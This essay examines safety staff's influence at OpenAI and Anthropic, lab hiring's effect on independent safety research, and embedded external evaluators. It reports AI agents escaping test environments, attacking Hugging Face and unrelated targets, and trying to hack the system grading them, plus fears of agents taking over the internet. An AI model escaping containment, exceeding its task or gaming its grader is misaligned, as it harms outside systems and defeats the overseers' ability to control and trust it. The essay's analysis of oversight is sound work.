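The stated reason for the firings was leaking, not dissent. A company can punish a leak without objecting to the leaker's opinions, or use the leak as an excuse to remove a critic. To tell which happened here, we would need to know what the three shared, with whom, and how OpenAI had treated similar cases. Either way, the firings could discourage others from speaking, because the most useful public warnings often depend on information the company considers secret.

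David Robinson resigned from OpenAI, so his case is separate from those of the three researchers the company fired. OpenAI's accusation against them is no evidence of why he left, and his resignation doesn't show that the company fired them for their views.

### Did incidents and public opinion matter more?

Executives had other reasons to change course in 2026. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems. In OpenAI's case, a group of AI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Both labs paused some tests while they added safeguards. According to 虎嗅网, Altman called the Hugging Face attack the first safety incident he had felt physically, and the attack triggered the petition a week later.

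In his September essay, Amodei also gave two reasons for slowing down, neither of which was pressure from staff. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The other was the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet.

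News reports disagree about what led Altman to consider slowing down. Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026) links his meeting with staff to growing concern about capable systems and the recent escapes. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* links it to warnings from researchers, including OpenAI's own scientists. The timing doesn't favour either explanation, since the meeting came three days after Coxon's resignation and less than two months after the attack.

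Public opinion is a third possible explanation. Sources close to the companies told Curi that executives had adapted to a political backlash and closer scrutiny of safety incidents. Once executives expected some regulation, they had a selfish reason to support it, because companies that take part can shape the rules. This self-interest explains OpenAI's support for the state bills at least as well as staff pressure does.

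Incidents and pressure from staff can also work together. Suppose an incident alone gives a 30% chance that a lab slows down, staff pressure alone gives 10%, and the two together give 70%. Worried staff then add 40 percentage points after an incident but only 10 in an ordinary month, assuming the lab would never slow down without either. Something like this seems likely, because insiders can tell executives whether an incident was a fluke and tell the public when a company is playing it down. If so, a worried person's influence would be concentrated in a few weeks of their career, and someone who left a year before the incident would miss those weeks.

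Comparing companies could help, since they all saw the same news. Zuckerberg opposed the petition while the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, which suggests that incidents and public opinion don't affect every company in the same way. But Meta differs from the other two in more than its staff's opinions. OpenAI and Anthropic both had embarrassing incidents of their own, as well as a lead that a general slowdown might help protect.

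### Policy positions and what labs built

Most of the staff's public requests were about policy, as were most of the changes they got. Only a few of the year's changes affected how the labs built or used their models.

| When (2026) | Change | What it affected | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI and Anthropic endorse the petition | Policy position | AI research may become too fast to control |
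| September | Anthropic commits to embedded evaluators | Outside oversight | Others should be able to verify its promises |
| September | OpenAI delays training its most powerful models | Model building | An internal model got unauthorised internet access |
| By October | OpenAI backs bills in Illinois and California | Policy position | What it was seeing in its own technology |
| November | Anthropic delays pretraining its next model | Model building | A higher standard of safety |
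| November | Anthropic adopts a 14-day wait after training | Use of new models in research | A first step towards limiting self-improvement |

OpenAI delayed training in direct response to an incident, so its delay is weak evidence about staff influence. Anthropic's delay is more interesting because Amodei said no security incident or credible concern about one had prompted it. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. Amodei called this substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

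METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled, so a six-week wait would lose about as much progress as the company made in 12 weeks the previous year. The actual loss is probably smaller because the company can keep improving its existing models and preparing for the next training run while it waits.

The delay also came nine months after Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause, and five months after it argued that if it stopped alone, it would mostly hand the lead to others. So the company was willing to give up some of its lead even though no promise required it to. Amodei writes that it has done so many times. Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts the company and sometimes doesn't.

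It is hard to say whether employees brought about this delay. Anthropic's alignment lead had publicly warned in September that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to describe an urgent debate at both companies. Many employees no longer believed that their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, and some wanted to stop training new ones. But Amodei has worried about AI since at least 2016 and might have ordered the delay even if his staff had been less worried. If so, the delay is stronger evidence that careful people matter when they run a company than when they work lower down.

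The delay did not visibly hurt shareholders either. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Other news may have contributed, but an executive who cared only about the share price would have had no reason to regret the decision that day.

The 14-day wait is a smaller change. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait two weeks before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. If it trained four such models a year, the waits would total 56 days. Researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait, so the company would lose only the extra help the new model would have provided.

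Keeping a model from the public may not slow development either. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. The public can't misuse a model it can't access, but a lab can still use an unreleased model to build the next one. An Anthropic spokesperson made a similar point, telling Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". Employees who fear self-improving AI need to change what the company trains and how it uses the results, and a campaign that only postpones a release may change neither.

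Some of Mills's sources feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Amodei has said he will extend the pretraining delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety by January. A long extension with no new incident, while rivals kept training, would be better evidence that careful people influence decisions than anything either company did in 2026.

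## What lab hiring does to independent and academic safety research

A researcher who joins a lab to influence its decisions usually gives up useful work elsewhere. One argument, which can be called the depletion claim, is that frontier labs outbid nonprofits, universities and governments for the most experienced safety researchers, so these institutions lose the people who train newcomers, criticise the labs and test their models.

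Most technical safety researchers still work outside the frontier labs, despite the labs' hiring. In the September 2025 count, only 90 of roughly 620 worked at frontier labs, and the whole field was growing by about 40% a year. But the count doesn't measure experience, so the labs could still have hired a large share of the field's most experienced researchers.

### When a move ends safety work

Suppose Maya supervises five junior safety researchers at a nonprofit, and they couldn't do useful work without her. If a lab hires her, the amount of safety work the world loses depends on what she does there.

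| What Maya does | Safety researchers at work outside labs | At labs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at the nonprofit | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Supervises five other juniors on the lab's safety team | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Does only her own safety research at the lab | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Joins a capabilities team | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Maya supervises the five juniors at the lab, and they would otherwise have found no safety job, safety work moves to the lab but doesn't shrink. However, six fewer people can criticise the labs without risking their jobs. If she only does her own research, she still counts as a safety researcher, but the five people on her old team no longer do useful safety work. A survey of who switches from safety to capabilities would miss that loss. The loss is smaller if someone else can supervise her old team, so its size depends on how scarce supervisors are.

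### The shortage of supervisors

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders from labs, nonprofits, government bodies and other organisations. The interviewees said there were many talented juniors but too few senior people to supervise them. More money doesn't quickly solve this, because each senior researcher can mentor only a few people before quality suffers.

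Organisations respond by hiring only people who need little supervision. They rely more on recommendations from trusted colleagues who have worked with the candidate than on interviews and publications. So when someone like Maya stops supervising, juniors lose both their training and the person best placed to recommend them.

The loss can also grow. If a supervisor trains one new supervisor every three years, and each new supervisor does the same, one supervisor becomes two after three years and four after six. Losing Maya in 2026 would then leave the field four supervisors short in 2032. If she trains people at the same rate inside the lab, the field still gains the new supervisors, but they start their careers as lab employees.

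MATS described its findings as impressions from interviews, not a quantitative study, and they don't show how much of the shortage lab hiring caused. Fast growth alone would produce a shortage. A field that grows 40% a year for five years ends up 5.4 times as large, so at most 19% of its people can have five years' experience in it, even if nobody leaves. Labs are short of supervisors too, so Maya's move might ease one shortage while worsening another.

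Policy organisations instead reported a shortage of people with direct experience of how governments work, which a lab job is unlikely to provide. MATS did fewer interviews about policy, so this finding is less certain.

AI could make senior people even more valuable. The interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years, and said experienced engineers were much better at spotting badly designed AI-written code. When Maya leaves, a nonprofit might then lose the work of fewer juniors, because AI agents could do some of it. But a lab with more computing power could offer her many more agents to direct. Juniors would also have fewer jobs in which to develop judgement like hers.

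### Pay and the move out of universities

Labs can pay far more than even a well-funded nonprofit. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. At Anthropic's average wage cost of well over $1 million a year per employee, that would pay fewer than 71 people for one year, with nothing left for computing or offices.

This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because Anthropic's average includes people who aren't safety researchers. A better test would follow Stern's study of biologists and compare the offers that the same safety researcher received from a lab, a nonprofit and a university. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. Many researchers would accept lower pay to stay independent, but a nonprofit can lose a supervisor even if most of its staff would never leave for money.

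The evidence on academics who leave for industry is better, though it covers AI research in general. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) measured moves in both directions and found a growing net flow from universities to companies, especially from elite institutions. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, a later study based on the publication database OpenAlex, describes a large movement of leading researchers into industry over the past decade, mostly to major technology companies. Young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions were the most likely to leave.

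Losing those people hurts universities most, because they might have supervised students for another 30 years. Their published work also tended to become less novel and less influential after they moved to industry. The move may not have made them worse researchers, because companies tend to hire people after an unusually successful period, when most people's next few papers would have attracted less attention anyway. Companies also keep some of their best work secret, so outsiders can't cite it.

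Secrecy itself reduces the value of safety research, though. If a researcher discovers a reliable way to detect deception in AI models and their employer doesn't publish it, only that lab becomes safer.

### What researchers gain at a lab

The best argument for moving to a lab is that some safety questions can't be answered outside one. Eastwood's *Study: Industry now dominates AI research* explains that universities and companies did roughly equal amounts of AI research until the early 2000s, but companies now have more computing power and data. An academic who wants to know how deception develops during a frontier model's training needs copies of the model saved at different stages, which labs rarely share.

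Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested the final version of a model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development. A dangerous model might also do damage inside the company before any outsider has tested it, for example by corrupting the training of its successor.

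Lab researchers can also get their results used. The people MATS interviewed distinguished research from implementation, which means building a safety measure into a product without making it worse at following instructions or writing code. They said nobody could study implementation outside frontier labs. But labs mostly fill implementation jobs with engineers they already employ, so an academic who joins to see a method used may still depend on product engineers to adopt it. This internal hiring gives some support to the plan of taking an engineering job at a lab and transferring to safety work later, as long as the transfer happens.

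Plenty of safety research doesn't need a lab's resources. Anthropic's automated researchers tested their fixes for deception on small models, and a university could study models of that size. Theoretical work and much of the work on regulation need even less.

### What the field may lose

A lab can withhold or soften what its researchers learn. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a private version of the report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also said the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

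METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's statement was accurate, but it made the company seem further from the threshold than its evidence indicated. An employee who noticed this could have complained internally, while an outsider with access and a right to publish could tell the public.

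Research agendas may narrow too. Lab safety teams have good reason to study their employer's current models, and a lab has little reason to fund research that might show that its whole approach is unsafe. Eastwood describes how companies now influence the direction of basic AI research, which affects even academics who stay at their universities. Most organisations in the MATS interviews wanted people who could quickly run experiments on existing agendas. MATS thought people who start new agendas might be worth more to the field, but a senior researcher may have less freedom to start one at a lab with a long list of urgent problems.

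This argument has less evidence than the one about secrecy. Labs have also given researchers freedom to pursue unusual ideas, and interpretability research developed partly inside them. Academics' work became less novel after they joined companies, which lends the argument some support, but nobody seems to have compared what safety researchers studied before and after joining a lab.

A simple formula shows how the gains and losses trade off. Suppose access and computing power raise a researcher's output by a fraction g, while secrecy and narrower questions destroy a fraction w of its value to the world. Ignoring supervision, the move helps if

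(1 + g) × (1 − w) > 1

which simplifies to

w < g / (1 + g)

If the lab makes Maya 50% more productive, the move is worthwhile only if her work loses less than a third of its value. If it doubles her output, she can lose up to half. The productivity gain is enormous for research that depends on watching a frontier model train, because she could do almost none of it elsewhere. But her public criticism of a lab's decisions would lose nearly all its value, because she could publish almost none of it as an employee. The field therefore needs some people inside and some outside, and paying experienced people to move becomes more harmful as fewer critics and evaluators remain.

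### Researchers who left for independent work

Some researchers have moved from labs to independent organizations. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team for METR, thought that holding AI progress at its present pace would be better than the faster pace companies wanted. He believed that researchers could build the technical tools for this, but that political will was missing, and so was legal protection for companies that might break competition law by agreeing to slow down together.

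Benton doubted the political will would appear "while the frontier is invisible to everyone outside the companies". A company could lose control of its systems, or begin an intelligence explosion, without the public finding out. He hoped METR could show that independent checks were possible and so change companies' incentives. He also wanted companies to report near-misses as well as accidents, and to meet minimum standards in their safety plans.

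He wasn't criticizing Anthropic in particular. He thought the company had avoided an incident as bad as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck. By his reasoning, a talented safety researcher could do more good by making every lab transparent than by making one lab somewhat more careful. That is plausible for someone with his experience, since METR is short of staff.

Josh Engels also left Google DeepMind for independent safety research, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026). Both cases show that researchers hired by a lab can later return to the outside field, and they may come back knowing where a company's risks are and which questions to ask. But two departures are few compared with the number of researchers Anthropic has been hiring.

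Former employees can also have conflicts of interest. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators rule out people who hold equity in the company they evaluate. Someone who leaves with stock would have to sell it or evaluate other companies.

### Evaluators inside the labs

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies while staying on another organisation's payroll. If this works well, a safety researcher could study unreleased models without becoming a lab employee.

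Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like" access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR staff office space, company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive information but cannot veto their reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

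A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire will study models' internal workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought Goodfire's role looked like contract work. The work may still make models safer, but it does little to inform the public.

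The terms differ a good deal, as three of the arrangements show.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Main task | Assessing the company's risks | Checking whether models try to undermine their own alignment or control | Reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can request redactions, and evidence from staff conversations needs its confirmation or independent proof | OpenAI can request redactions, and no results about internal-only models |

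NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) compares OpenAI's terms for evaluators with Sam Altman's promise in September of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

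OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for such work yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers will at least be able to see the gaps in its access.

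### Does embedding remove the need to choose?

Researchers who mainly want to check a lab's claims have much less reason to take a job there if they can embed as outside evaluators. An embedded evaluator can read internal evidence and still tell the public that a company's statement was misleading. Benton's move to METR makes more sense if METR's staff can work inside the labs.

Embedded evaluation does much less for someone who wants to invent new safety methods. Embedded evaluators work for a limited time on agreed questions, while a researcher developing a new way to train models may need years of access and the freedom to follow unexpected results. The arrangements also do little for universities. Neither company named a university among its evaluators, though Anthropic said it was talking to several more organisations.

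Embedding also draws on the same scarce people. METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI together need 12 people, who will have less time to supervise juniors elsewhere. Smaller organisations may also struggle with security. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Security is therefore a real concern, though a lab could also use it as an excuse to keep critics out.

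### How independent embedded evaluators are

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a company would normally have to step aside from auditing it.

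Gyges is right about the difference in authority, since Anthropic can end METR's access but a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor. In an earlier clarification, METR similarly said it had not meant to claim that it audited labs or provided meaningful oversight.

The complaint about staffing also has some merit. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about fifteen interviews, roughly one for every 350 employees. The team could answer a narrow question this way, but it could easily miss something nobody thought to mention.

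METR's conduct is better evidence of its independence than its social ties are, and it gives a more favourable picture. METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of the company's models, and it published a correction that must have been unwelcome to the company. The lack of payment matters because merely imagining that the company had hired them made the auditors in the experiment described earlier more lenient. Working in Anthropic's offices for months could have a similar effect even without pay, although one report is too little evidence to tell.

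METR has also gained more freedom to describe the limits on its work. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. In November, METR could disclose Anthropic's redactions and list important evidence it had seen but could not discuss. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove information that could speed up other developers, which is a legitimate safety reason as well as a commercial one.

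Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement. Readers who know evidence is missing can discount a conclusion, but they still can't check it. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) argues that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to take control, so society can't build safety standards on evaluators' private judgement. If the science were more mature, evaluators could report the results of standard tests, and their friendships would matter less.

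Stricter rules on independence would make the shortage of senior people worse. OpenAI already has the right to approve which Transluce staff take part, partly to screen for conflicts of interest, and its protocols include cooling-off periods. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to an OpenAI Foundation committee that includes Paul Christiano, who has career ties to both OpenAI and METR. Excluding everyone with such ties would disqualify many of the people who know how to evaluate frontier models, and nonprofits and universities could replace them only if they kept enough supervisors to train others.
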